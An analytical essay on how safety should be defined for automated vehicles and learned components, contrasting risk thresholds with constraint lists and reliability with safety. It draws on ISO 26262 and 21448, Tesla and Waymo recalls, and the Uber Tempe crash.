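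These are good reasons to distrust a low error rate, but the definition has two weaknesses. It calls for reducing or minimising risk and uncertainty but sets no limit on either, so it can show that one vehicle is safer than another but not that either is safe enough. It also does not settle which of two systems is safer when one has lower risk and the other has lower uncertainty. Suppose one detector has missed one pedestrian in 1,000 over several years of use, and a newer one has missed one in 2,000 during six weeks of summer tests. The newer detector has the lower estimated risk but the greater uncertainty.

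In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2024) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI" and treats uncertainty as a limit on how confidently anyone can claim that freedom. This seems better than the 1998 definition by expectation, which merged safety with the evidence for it.

### Who is harmed, and which rules are broken

An expected cost is a single number that does not reflect who bears the cost. Varshney partly recognises this problem and suggests limiting how much higher the risk may be for protected groups than for everyone else. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen make this one of their main objections to defining safety by risk.

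The evidence comes largely from robotaxis in American cities. In San Francisco in 2023, emergency responders reported at least 55 incidents of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74. Many of the incidents involved no collision. A robotaxi that could not handle a situation might stop in the road, which lowered its own crash risk but obstructed fire crews. Nobody definitively showed that any of the incidents had harmed a person, but delays to fire engines put people at risk, and crews had to deal with the cars as well as the emergency.

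The reports show a kind of danger that a count of the vehicle's own crashes would miss, but they do not show that robotaxis were worse than human drivers. They come from one side of a dispute, and Koopman and Widen do not compare the counts with the number of robotaxi trips or with obstruction by human drivers, who they acknowledge make the same kinds of mistake.

Koopman and Widen also imagine automated driving that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. Koopman reports elsewhere that about 40,000 people die on US roads each year, and that 7,522 of those who died in 2022 were pedestrians. On those figures, total deaths would fall to about 20,000, of which some 15,000 would be pedestrians. Deaths among everyone else would fall from about 32,500 to about 5,000. People inside cars would be much safer, partly at the expense of people who may never ride in one. This would be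 a success under a positive risk balance based on total deaths.

Breaking rules raises a similar difficulty. One manufacturer had to recall a driving system it had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour. Suppose a study found that rolling through empty junctions reduced rear-end collisions and so saved lives overall. Koopman and Widen think people would still consider the system an unreasonable risk, because it automates breaking the law.

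This counts more against positive risk balance than against the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO 26262 appeals to society's moral concepts, so an assessor could still call a doubling of pedestrian deaths unreasonable. In a related criticism, Nolte and colleagues argue that existing definitions of risk already allow for more than total physical harm. Koopman and Widen argue that a standard should state what it requires rather than rely on engineers to interpret the old terms more broadly, because companies that want only to comply have a strong incentive to choose the cheapest interpretation.

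### Safety as constraints met

Koopman and Widen propose replacing the single threshold with a list of requirements. They consider a system acceptable if it "meets all safety constraints as shown by a safety case". A safety constraint is a limit that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or on another aspect of the system. They advise against using "safe" alone and prefer "acceptably safe".

Engineers already use constraints in a more technical sense. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the examples of a car that never exceeds the speed limit and a small drone that never hits the ceiling. Koopman and Widen's constraints can also apply to patterns across a whole fleet, such as harm concentrated in one group. They can include the older criteria too, both the absence of unreasonable risk and a positive risk balance.

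The usual restriction to a given operating environment is deliberately left out. A human driver can decide not to set off in a snowstorm, but a vehicle with no driver must recognise when conditions have moved outside its operational design domain and respond acceptably. For the delivery vehicle, the safety claim would now cover a sudden downpour on a dry-day route.

Koopman's slides *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (29 June 2025) restated the proposal with the same definitions and a comparison with food. Koopman argued that nobody choosing between something poisonous, something non-toxic and something edible would want to eat the merely non-toxic one. In this comparison, absence of unreasonable risk means only "not dangerous enough to be recalled".

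In a later essay, *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a city where every automated car drives like an average 18-year-old. The roads might become much more dangerous even if no car had a defect that anyone could identify and recall. This is a good objection to American recall practice, which looks for specific defects, but a weaker one to the phrase "unreasonable risk" itself. Under the UN and EU definition, those cars would pose an unreasonable risk, because 18-year-olds on average have more crashes than competent and careful drivers.

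The essay also gives the fullest list of constraints. Automated vehicles should do no more harm overall than comparable human-driven ones, and should avoid crashes as well as a competent commercial driver. They should not substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group of road users, have unresolved defects of the kind that lead to recalls, or drive in ways for which a person would lose their licence. They should obey the rules of the road unless there is a good reason not to, and conform to industry standards for safety and security. They should not make the transport system as a whole more dangerous, for example by drawing passengers away from buses and trains. Each constraint sets a level that is good enough. A vehicle may not fall short on one constraint to do better on another, but once it meets them all, further improvement is optional.

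### Who sets the constraints, and what if they conflict?

Koopman answers the first question by giving stakeholders a say in the thresholds, but neither the essay nor the definitions specify who decides when stakeholders disagree. If every stakeholder had a veto, one resident who wanted no delivery vehicles could make the vehicle unacceptable. If the builder chose whom to consult, the definition would be as lenient as the one in UL 4600. A vehicle that often failed to detect wheelchair users could also meet every constraint if nobody had thought to ask for one about them. Koopman and Widen try to prevent this by requiring a "comprehensive" set of constraints and that everyone who might suffer a loss be identified. Habli recommends involving affected people directly or through representatives they trust, such as regulators. That is sensible, but regulators then need a way to settle disagreements.

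Conflicts between constraints are a more serious problem. Koopman and Widen suggest that a vehicle should pull out of the traffic lane whenever a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk its software estimates. Suppose the delivery vehicle must also never drive towards a person. In a narrow street with people along both kerbs, it cannot obey both rules. If every constraint is absolute, the vehicle is unacceptable, and so is any other vehicle that might enter such a street. The original objection about dangerous conditions then applies to constraints as well.

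Koopman avoids this mostly by setting limits that are not absolute. The rule about road law has an exception for justified deviations, and several others require only that a vehicle do as well as a reasonable human driver. The builders could likewise limit how often the delivery vehicle may obstruct a fire engine. But a limit on how often something bad may happen is a risk threshold, so a workable list of constraints contains many such thresholds.

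Refusing to trade one constraint against another also has a drawback. In the essay's most extreme example, automation cuts American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Koopman expects the public to reject this, and with good reason. Yet returning to human drivers would mean 30,000 more deaths a year. The example shows that people care about more than the total number of deaths, but not that their other concerns should always outweigh it. A definition of safety that allows no trade-offs settles this moral question in advance.

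A reader commenting on the essay raised a related point about the constraint on the transport system. If robotaxis let people make trips they could not make before, total deaths may rise because people travel more, but the value of those trips should also be counted. The reader noted that a strictly enforced 40 mph motorway limit would also save lives, but doubted that society would or should accept it.

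### The case for keeping the threshold

Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, recommend keeping the absence of unreasonable risk as the main claim of a safety case for automated vehicles. Engineers in the field already largely agree on this claim, and it makes clear that some risk will remain. Loba and colleagues worry that promising "safety" without qualification encourages the public to expect zero risk, which no manufacturer can deliver. They would place an explanation of the remaining risk near the top of the argument, where assessors and other outsiders can find it.

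Under the main claim in Loba and colleagues' version, the builders must show that the vehicle meets several criteria rather than relying on a single total. These criteria depend on what different stakeholders will accept. Some are global and concern the fleet's overall statistics, while others concern particular scenarios. For each known hazardous scenario, the builders estimate the risk, set a tolerable level, and add precautions until the vehicle reaches it. A limit for pedestrians at crossings could reveal a rise in pedestrian deaths even while total deaths fell. Loba and colleagues also allow for harms other than injury, such as a loss of mobility. Nolte and colleagues would extend harm to breaches of the law, which would include the rolling stops.

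A threshold definition that includes separate criteria, each of which a vehicle must meet, differs little from Koopman and Widen's definition. Both also depend on turning a society's moral views into limits that engineers can use, and Braun and colleagues point out that nobody has fully worked out how to do this. The threshold definition has the advantage of giving a reason for each constraint, which is that breaking it would expose somebody to a risk they should not have to accept. People can argue from that reason when two constraints conflict. Koopman and Widen are right, however, that a company can easily satisfy a vague threshold on paper. The builders of the delivery vehicle would do best to claim that its risk on the named streets is not unreasonable, and to support that claim with separate published limits for wheelchair users, other pedestrians and obstructed fire engines, so that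 a low overall number of collisions could not make up for exceeding any of them.

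## Why failure-free operation is not the same as safety

None of those limits refers to failures, although the 2022 definition puts failures first. A manufacturer might still offer a low failure rate as proof of safety, because engineers have established ways to calculate it. The strength of that evidence depends on which failures the rate includes and how much of the danger comes from failures.

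### Reliability and its formula

Reliability is the probability that a system or component operates without failure for a given time under given conditions. De Florio (2016), in *Application-level Fault-Tolerance Protocols*, a textbook on software that keeps working despite faults, writes it as R(t), the probability that a system works correctly throughout a period of length t, given that it was working correctly at the start. The probability of a failure during the period is 1 − R(t).

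Availability is the probability that the system is working at a particular moment. A controller that crashes ten times a day and restarts within a second is almost always available, but it will rarely run for a full day without failing.

The formula is simplest when the failure rate, λ, is constant. In any very short time dt, a working system then has a probability λ × dt of failing and 1 − λ × dt of surviving. To survive a long period it must survive every short stretch in turn, and multiplying all those probabilities together gives

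R(t) = exp(−λt).

The mean time to failure is 1/λ. Suppose the delivery vehicle's controller fails once in 1,000 hours on average, so λ is 0.001 per hour. Its reliability over a ten-hour shift is exp(−0.01), or about 99 per cent. Over 1,000 hours it is exp(−1), or about 37 per cent, so most such controllers fail before their mean time to failure.

A constant failure rate implies that the system does not age. This is a fair approximation for many electronic parts in the middle of their lives, but not for brake pads, which wear out. Software does not wear out, but its failure rate can still change. A bug usually produces the same wrong result whenever the same circumstances recur, so a program's failure rate is the rate at which those circumstances occur. The pedestrian detector's rate could change as soon as the vehicle moved to a street with more wheelchair users.

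### Harmless and dangerous failures

R(t) treats a failure that stops the vehicle exactly like one that disables its brakes. To separate them, engineers split the failure rate into two parts:

λ = λ_H + λ_D,

where λ_H is the rate of harmless failures and λ_D is the rate of dangerous failures, which put the system into a hazardous state. If somebody repairs the harmless failures as they occur, the probability of getting through a period without a dangerous one is exp(−λ_D t), and the mean time to dangerous failure is 1/λ_D. ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades components by this second figure. Three to ten years counts as low, ten to thirty as medium, and thirty to a hundred as high.

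A switch that starts and stops a motor can stick at "off", which keeps the motor from running and hurts nobody, or at "on", which leaves an operator unable to stop the motor. Two makes of switch that stick equally often are equally reliable, but the one that nearly always sticks at "off" is much safer.

Designers can often choose which way a system fails. Suppose a spring applies the delivery vehicle's brake, and the controller has to keep supplying current to hold the brake off. If the controller crashes, the current stops and the spring brings the vehicle to a halt. In a different design, the brake needs current to engage, and the motor keeps running at the last speed it was given. Although the software fails equally often in both designs, a crash in the second leaves the vehicle rolling down the street with nothing to stop it.

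Even stopping is not always harmless, because a stopped vehicle can block a fire engine. Failures that are harmless individually can also become dangerous when many happen at once. Koopman and Widen describe mass strandings of robotaxis, one of which apparently began when a concert on a different street overloaded the mobile phone network. An analyst who assessed each stop separately could classify all of them as harmless.

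### Leveson's thesis

The best-known statement of the difference comes from Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011): "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety."

The argument that failure-free operation is not sufficient for safety starts from accidents in which every component did what its designers required. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, the movement produced brief false signals, which was normal for the legs. The software treated these signals as a sign that the craft had landed, as its engineers had understood such signals to be. It shut down the descent engines, and the craft crashed. More reliable software would not have prevented the crash, because it would also have shut down the engines. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, because the cause lay in how working parts affected one another.

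One objection is that the spacecraft as a whole failed, since its purpose was to land. Leveson answers with the example of a chemical plant that reliably produces chemicals while releasing toxic material into its surroundings. The plant does its job but violates a constraint on how it may do that job. This answer works only if the constraint is not also one of the plant's requirements, and an engineer could reasonably list it as one.

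Reliability is not necessary for safety either, because designers can make a system fail into a safe state, as with the spring brake. Leveson also gives the example of human operators who have prevented accidents by ignoring a procedure that did not suit the circumstances, which made them unreliable but safe. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, by contrast, operators contributed to the accident by doing what they had been trained to do.

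Making a system more reliable can sometimes make it less safe. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the damage may be worse. The textbook chapter *Safety* borrows this example from Leveson and adds a remedy, a valve that releases gas before the pressure becomes dangerous. The tank's walls can then be thinner and less reliable, but the valve must be reliable.

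Leveson applies the same argument to people and organisations, using the example of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Those who designed the ship, planned the harbour and scheduled the sailings made sensible decisions on the information they had, without knowing how these would combine. The example is less clear-cut than the lander, because the crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that employees can make an accident more likely without neglecting any duty, by doing their jobs very reliably in pursuit of production targets.

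If Leveson is right, all four combinations of reliability and safety are possible. Versions of the delivery vehicle can illustrate each of them:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable** | Parts rarely break, and the vehicle slows to a crawl whenever anyone is near | Parts rarely break and the detector meets its target of 99 pedestrians in 100, but it misses most wheelchair users |
| **Unreliable** | The controller often crashes, and a spring brake then leaves the vehicle harmlessly parked on a quiet street | The controller often crashes, and the motor keeps running with no brake |

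The unreliable but safe vehicle would be a poor investment because staff would spend much of their time retrieving it. It is safe only in the sense that it avoids injury, damage and the other harms that safety standards usually cover, so it would not be safe if late parcels also counted as losses.

### Two controllers compared

A more reliable controller can be less safe, as an example with invented figures shows. Controller A fails once in 1,000 hours, but a spring brake makes 99 per cent of its failures harmless, and it never puts the vehicle into a hazardous state in any other way. Controller B fails only once in 100,000 hours, but half of its failures are dangerous. It also puts the vehicle into a hazardous state twice in every 100,000 hours while meeting its specification, perhaps because the specification lets it drive too fast past parked vans.

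If d is the share of failures that are dangerous, and s is the rate of hazardous states that arise without any failure, the rate of hazardous events is

h = λd + s.

| Events per 100,000 hours | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| All failures | 100 | 1 |
| Dangerous failures | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hazardous states without a failure | 0 | 2 |
| All hazardous events | 1 | 2.5 |

B is 100 times more reliable than A and 2.5 times more hazardous.

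Suppose an owner runs 100 vehicles for ten hours a day. With controller A, one vehicle breaks down on an average day, and the owner will probably complain to the manufacturer. With controller B, one breaks down about every 100 days, and the owner might be very pleased. Over 400 days, the B fleet would have four failures, two of them dangerous, and eight other hazardous events that would not appear in a log of failures. That is ten hazardous events, compared with four for the A fleet. Even if the manufacturer eliminated all of B's failures, B would still enter a hazardous state twice as often as A.

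The result depends heavily on the figure of 1 per cent, though. A fails so often that each extra percentage point of dangerous failures adds another hazardous event per 100,000 hours. If 2.5 per cent of A's crashes were dangerous, the two controllers would be equally hazardous, and at 5 per cent A would be twice as bad as B. Four more dangerous crashes in every hundred, such as stops outside fire stations, would be enough to reach that level. A company that relies on failures being harmless therefore needs good evidence that they are. The calculation also gives every hazardous event the same weight, but an owner would want to know how severe the resulting collisions would be.

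### Recalls of software that did what it was built to do

In January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars that it had programmed to roll through stop signs. The "rolling stop" function was part of Full Self-Driving (Beta), software that drives the car under the driver's supervision. Tesla explained how the function worked in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator. A car with the function switched on rolled through, at up to 5.6 miles an hour, only if the junction had stop signs on every side, visibility was good, every road into the junction had a limit of 30 miles an hour or less, and the software had detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

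Tesla estimated that 100 per cent of the recalled cars had the defect, which was a feature its engineers had written on purpose. The company had introduced the function in October 2020 and knew of no crashes or injuries connected with it. After two meetings with the regulator, Tesla decided to recall the cars and switched the function off through a software update. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, maintained that "there were no safety issues" because the car went ahead only when the view was clear (Claims Journal, 2022).

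With no known crashes, the recall does not prove that the function was dangerous. But Musk's defence depends on what the software detected, which may differ from what was there. If the software misses a cyclist, a full stop gives it more time to correct the mistake and the cyclist more time to react. A car that rolls through loses some of that time each time, no matter how reliably the function works.

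A more recent recall involved Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and carried on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. The filing reports neither a broken part nor a failure to detect the water, but Waymo left the section on the cause blank, so it is not certain that the car was following a rule its programmers had chosen. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict when and where its cars could drive. This made the cars less likely to encounter a flooded road but did not change what they would do on one.

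Waymo's recall of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 involved both a wrong prediction and a rule that worked as intended but set a bad priority. The company had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles such as buses. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that an August update had changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing then wrongly calculated that they were in its way, and drove past it. There were no collisions, but Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations. Waymo's remedy gave staying stopped for a school bus priority over keeping out of its way. Better prediction alone would have made the behaviour rarer but left the bad priority in place.

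Waymo's update may not have fixed the problem. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in a register of AI incidents, states that NHTSA began examining the update on 6 November 2026. Most of the incidents reported to NHTSA happened after Waymo finished installing it.

Manufacturers sometimes do not separate a bad rule from a missed detection. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones, and on 18 May 2026 seven of them drove between cones into active work lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company attributed this to wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". A strict count of failures would include the unrecognised zones but might leave out the wrong priorities, though both endanger road workers equally. Such problems continued after the July recall. In November,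 days after California barred its cars from freeways, Waymo issued two more recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). They covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped when police signalled to them by hand.

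### Dobbe's charge against AI safety research

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, argues that much work on AI safety is about the reliability of models. The brief responds to the first *International AI Safety Report*. That report, by 96 experts, defined an AI system's safety as the property of avoiding harmful outputs and concluded that no current method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe actions. Dobbe objects that this conclusion is about how consistently models behave. An engineer can assess a model's reliability in isolation, but its safety depends on the people who use it, their training and procedures, and whatever the model is connected to.

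Dobbe uses face recognition as an example of a reliable but unsafe system. The more accurate it becomes, the better it serves someone who wants to single out and mistreat a particular group. Weather prediction in aviation is the example of an unreliable but safe system. A wrong forecast can be expensive but is usually tolerable, because pilots receive live measurements and have trained for sudden weather changes.

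Both examples are somewhat weaker than they look. Somebody intends the harm from face recognition, whereas system safety mostly deals with harm that nobody wants, so the example supports a broader meaning of safety than Leveson's thesis needs. The forecasts are harmless only because the live measurements and the pilots are dependable. As with the valve on the gas tank, some part of the system must reliably catch the other parts' errors. A more modest version of Dobbe's point still holds, which is that the reliable part need not be the model.

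The charge is also slightly unfair to the experts. Their definition includes use for nefarious purposes and costly malfunctions in high-stakes settings, and they acknowledged a need for system safety methods. Dobbe recognises both points but notes that the recommendation about system safety is missing from their executive summary.

There is separate support for the charge in *Safety*, which describes many projects that treat a model's robustness as if it were a safety strategy. A model f is robust around an input x if every sufficiently similar input x′ produces the same output:

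d(x, x′) < ε implies f(x) = f(x′),

where d measures the difference between two inputs and ε is the largest difference considered. This condition does not require the output to be correct. If the delivery vehicle's detector misses a wheelchair user in a photograph, and also misses the same person when the image is slightly darker, blurred or tilted, it is perfectly robust around that photograph.

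### Safety as restricted reliability

Some researchers see a much smaller gap between reliability and safety. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) defines reliability claims as claims about the probability of failures, and safety claims as claims about the probability of safety-relevant failures. Because both need the same statistical reasoning, the paper uses "reliability" and "safety" interchangeably when referring to the probability of safety-relevant failures.

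They still judge the model as part of a system. They begin with hazards and safety targets for the whole system, work out what these require of the learned component, and only then estimate how often it will misclassify an input. This approach gives engineers something they can measure, which Leveson's thesis alone does not. It also fits one part of the comparison between the controllers, since λ_D is itself a reliability figure that counts only dangerous failures.

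It does not fit the other part, the two occasions per 100,000 hours on which controller B puts the vehicle in a hazardous state without failing. Whether those occasions are a counterexample depends on what "failure" means. Under Leveson's definition, which depends on what the designers required, B did not fail on those occasions. Without any requirements, stated or assumed, nothing could count as a failure.

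But people also use "failure" for any behaviour that falls short of what the situation needed. Dong and colleagues appear to use it this way when they attribute several deaths to failures of learning-based systems in Uber's and Tesla's cars. In a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot did not brake for a lorry crossing the road. Dobbe's 2022 chapter quotes the official investigators, who found that the system "was not designed to, and could not," identify the lorry. In this sense the system failed, because it did not do what the driver needed, even though it worked as designed.

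The automotive standards show the same division. Koopman and Widen note that ISO 26262 defines malfunctions relative to the "design intent", and so implicitly treats a vehicle that perfectly fulfils its design intent as safe. ISO 21448 adds functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in a specification or limits of performance that can lead to hazardous behaviour even when nothing has broken.

Under the broader meaning, B's two extra occasions count as failures, so B has three failures per 100,000 hours, of which 2.5 are relevant to safety. A has 100, of which one is relevant to safety. Restricted reliability now ranks the controllers correctly, and Dong and colleagues are right that it measures safety. But B is still about 33 times more reliable than A overall, so Leveson's thesis remains true of reliability as people ordinarily measure it. The two positions are compatible because they concern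 different sets of failures.

The broader meaning of failure suits learned components such as the pedestrian detector, which has no full specification. Counting only departures from a specification would miss many of its mistakes. Researchers instead compare each output with the label a person would give the image, which is close to asking what was needed. But people can disagree about what was needed, as Musk and the regulator did over the stop signs, and the failure rate then depends on whose judgment is used.

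It seems clearer to use "failure" only for departures from a stated requirement, which an engineer can check against a document, and to count hazardous states separately, whether or not anything failed. People who prefer restricted reliability have to do much the same work, because they must decide which events are relevant to safety before counting them. If nobody has thought of flooded roads, they will not count a car that slows down and drives into the water.

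## Danger when nothing has malfunctioned

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards such as a car driving into floodwater with every part in working order. The standard concerns the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. BSI, the British standards body, describes its subject as "hazardous behavior in the absence of faults".

### Insufficiencies and their triggers

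Functional insufficiencies come in two kinds. An insufficiency of specification means the builders asked for the wrong thing or left something out, either for the whole vehicle or for one of its electronic parts. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the technology can do. Koopman and Widen note that every system with external sensors has such limits, because some radar pulses produce no return, every sensor has a finite range, and some objects are hidden behind others.

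An insufficiency can lie dormant for years. A triggering condition is the specific circumstance in which it leads to hazardous behaviour. In the delivery vehicle, a performance insufficiency might cause harm as follows:

1. The camera cannot show dark objects clearly against a low sun. This is the insufficiency.
2. On a winter morning, the vehicle turns into a street with the sun at the far end. This is the triggering condition.
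3. The detector marks nobody, and the vehicle continues at 15 kilometres an hour. This is the hazardous behaviour.
4. A woman steps off the kerb 12 metres ahead, about three seconds away.
5. If she does not get out of the way and no supervisor stops the vehicle, it hits her.

An inadequate specification can be just as dangerous. Suppose the builders required the controller to brake when a marked person is within five metres. At 15 kilometres an hour, the vehicle travels about 2.1 metres in the half second before the brakes engage, and on dry paving it needs another 2.2 metres to stop. On a dry day, a shopkeeper washes the pavement. The water halves the grip, which doubles the braking distance, so the vehicle now needs about 6.4 metres in all. It detects a person at five metres, brakes exactly as required, and hits them at nearly 9 kilometres an hour.

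The low sun and the wet paving make the vehicle behave dangerously whether or not anyone is there. Sometimes, though, the trigger is the person at risk, such as someone whose clothing the detector does not recognise. This kind of problem is harder to find in advance, because an engineer can check the camera against a low sun on an empty street but has to think of the clothing before testing it.

People's mistakes can also be triggers. GlobalSpec's summary of the standard's scope distinguishes direct misuse, which could lead directly to hazardous behaviour, from indirect misuse, which prevents the driver from controlling that behaviour. A depot worker who sends the delivery vehicle to an unapproved street commits direct misuse, and a supervisor who stops watching commits indirect misuse. The standard covers both if the builders could reasonably have foreseen them. It does not cover deliberate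 abuse, such as using a fake hand to fool a steering-wheel sensor.

The 2019 definition, which BSI (2023) reproduces, listed foreseeable misuse as a separate source of hazards. In the 2022 definitions that Koopman and Widen set out, a performance insufficiency can include an inability to prevent indirect misuse, or to detect it and limit its effects. The vehicle itself therefore has an insufficiency if it cannot detect that its supervisor has stopped watching.

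### Four groups of scenarios

ISO (2022) divides the situations a vehicle may meet into four "scenario areas", according to whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The delivery vehicle's might include these:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A person in ordinary clothes crosses on an overcast day, and tests show that the vehicle stops | The vehicle drives towards a low sun |
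| **Unknown** | A person carrying a cello crosses; nobody has tested this, but the vehicle would stop | A person in a carnival costume crosses; nobody has tested this, and the vehicle would not stop |

Engineers deal with a known hazardous scenario by changing the vehicle or restricting its use, for instance by keeping it off east-facing streets on winter mornings. They look for unknown hazardous scenarios through analysis, simulation and driving. They aim to reduce the number that remain unknown until the remaining risk is no longer unreasonable.

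Discovering a dangerous scenario does not by itself make the vehicle safer. When an engineer finds out about the costume, the scenario only moves from unknown to known. The number of scenarios in the group is also a poor measure of the danger, because one common scenario can injure more people than a hundred rare ones. Koopman and Widen add that the standard is based on the assumption that builders can make their specifications complete enough before they release the vehicle. That is a large assumption on public roads, where rare events may first appear after release.

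### What counts as a failure of a trained detector

A camera dazzled by the sun is easy to classify, but a detector that misses someone in unusual clothing is harder, because engineers need a specification to tell whether a part has departed from it. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' unchanged adoption of the ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, explains that in machine learning the choice of training data, together with the loss function, replaces a formal specification. No individual statement specifies how the detector should handle unusual clothing, so an engineer cannot trace a mistake back to one.

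*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng et al., 2023) cites the slogan "data is the new specification". The National Academies say that such a specification will always be incomplete, because nobody can collect data for every possible input. Engineers have to assume that an image between two training examples should get an answer between their labels, but some learning methods do not reliably behave that way.

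Writing down a requirement does not remove the difficulty. TR 5469 considers the goal of detecting all pedestrians on the road and asks how anyone could define every form a pedestrian might take, such as a person in a wheelchair. It notes that some existing standards for person detection reduce the task to requiring that a set number of pixels or measurements return a value within a stated tolerance. An engineer can check that requirement, but someone still has to show that meeting it is enough to detect people.

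If a man in a padded lobster costume walks in front of the delivery vehicle on carnival day and the detector does not detect him, the cause could be a malfunction, a performance limit or a gap in the specification.

ISO 26262 gives some support to calling the miss a malfunction, because it defines malfunctions relative to the design intent, and nobody intended the vehicle to drive into people in costume. The miss also resembles a systematic failure, which follows deterministically from its cause and which engineers can eliminate only by changing the design, the manufacturing process or something similar. A typical detector will miss the man every time it receives the same image, and retraining it changes the design. Calling the miss a malfunction is useful because it leaves the builders no excuse. But Bensalem and colleagues observe that failures of learned models are "too easy to find",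 and doubt that a perfect model exists for any real application. If every miss is a malfunction, every pedestrian detector is malfunctioning when it leaves the factory, and engineers can no longer use the word to distinguish the detectors that need repair.

If the detector missed the man even though its training photographs included plenty of people in costume, the miss is better described as a performance limit. According to TR 5469, what is in the data is "likely learned, but not always perfectly". The National Academies similarly warn that learned vision systems will never be perfect and tend to make more mistakes in less common situations. A performance limit is a reason to add a second sensor or lower the speed, which would help people whatever they are wearing. But a company can also call a miss a limit of the technology when 500 more photographs would have fixed it.

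If the photographs included no costumes, the miss looks more like a gap in the specification, because the developers never showed the detector what they wanted. But the photographs are better understood as an incomplete and sometimes mistaken translation of the requirement to detect people than as the whole specification. Suppose the people who labelled the photographs forgot to mark anyone in a wheelchair. If the data were the whole specification, a detector that ignored wheelchair users would conform to it perfectly. Engineers call such labels errors because they compare them with the requirement to detect people, which comes from outside the data.

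The right answer depends on why the detector missed the man. Engineers can start by running the recorded image through an undamaged copy of the software. If the copy detects him, the miss was a malfunction caused by a fault in the vehicle's computer. A cracked lens would show in the image. If the copy misses him too, they can check the written requirements and the photographs. If the requirements left out people in costume, the gap is in the specification of the vehicle. If the requirements covered them but the photographs did not, the gap is in the specification of the detector. If both covered them, the detector has reached a limit of its performance.

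The two car standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, overlap. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which presents a method for analysing errors in automated driving, notes that both cover hazards from functional insufficiencies in components. ISO 26262 does not adequately cover insufficiencies in AI components, while ISO 21448 explicitly includes them.

In the 2022 definition of safety, a malfunction comes under "failures", and the other two answers come under "conditions". The vehicle is dangerous in all three cases, but the classification affects what people investigate. If the detector still meets its target of detecting 99 pedestrians in 100, its weakness with costumes is a condition present in every copy of the software since training, and a builder who investigates only failures will overlook it.

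### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car. The driving system had reported no sensor or system failures during the trip (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

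The system's radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The later classifications came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
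| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
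| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The sensors detected her in plenty of time, but the software's predictions were wrong because it discarded the object's earlier positions each time the classification changed. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the software had no continuous record of her movement. It instead based its predictions on the usual behaviour of whatever it currently classified her as. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally travel along it, and the software predicted that an unknown object would stay still.

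Uber had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians who cross away from a marked crossing. The software did not assign them the goal of reaching the other side. It could still have predicted her path from her speed and direction if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

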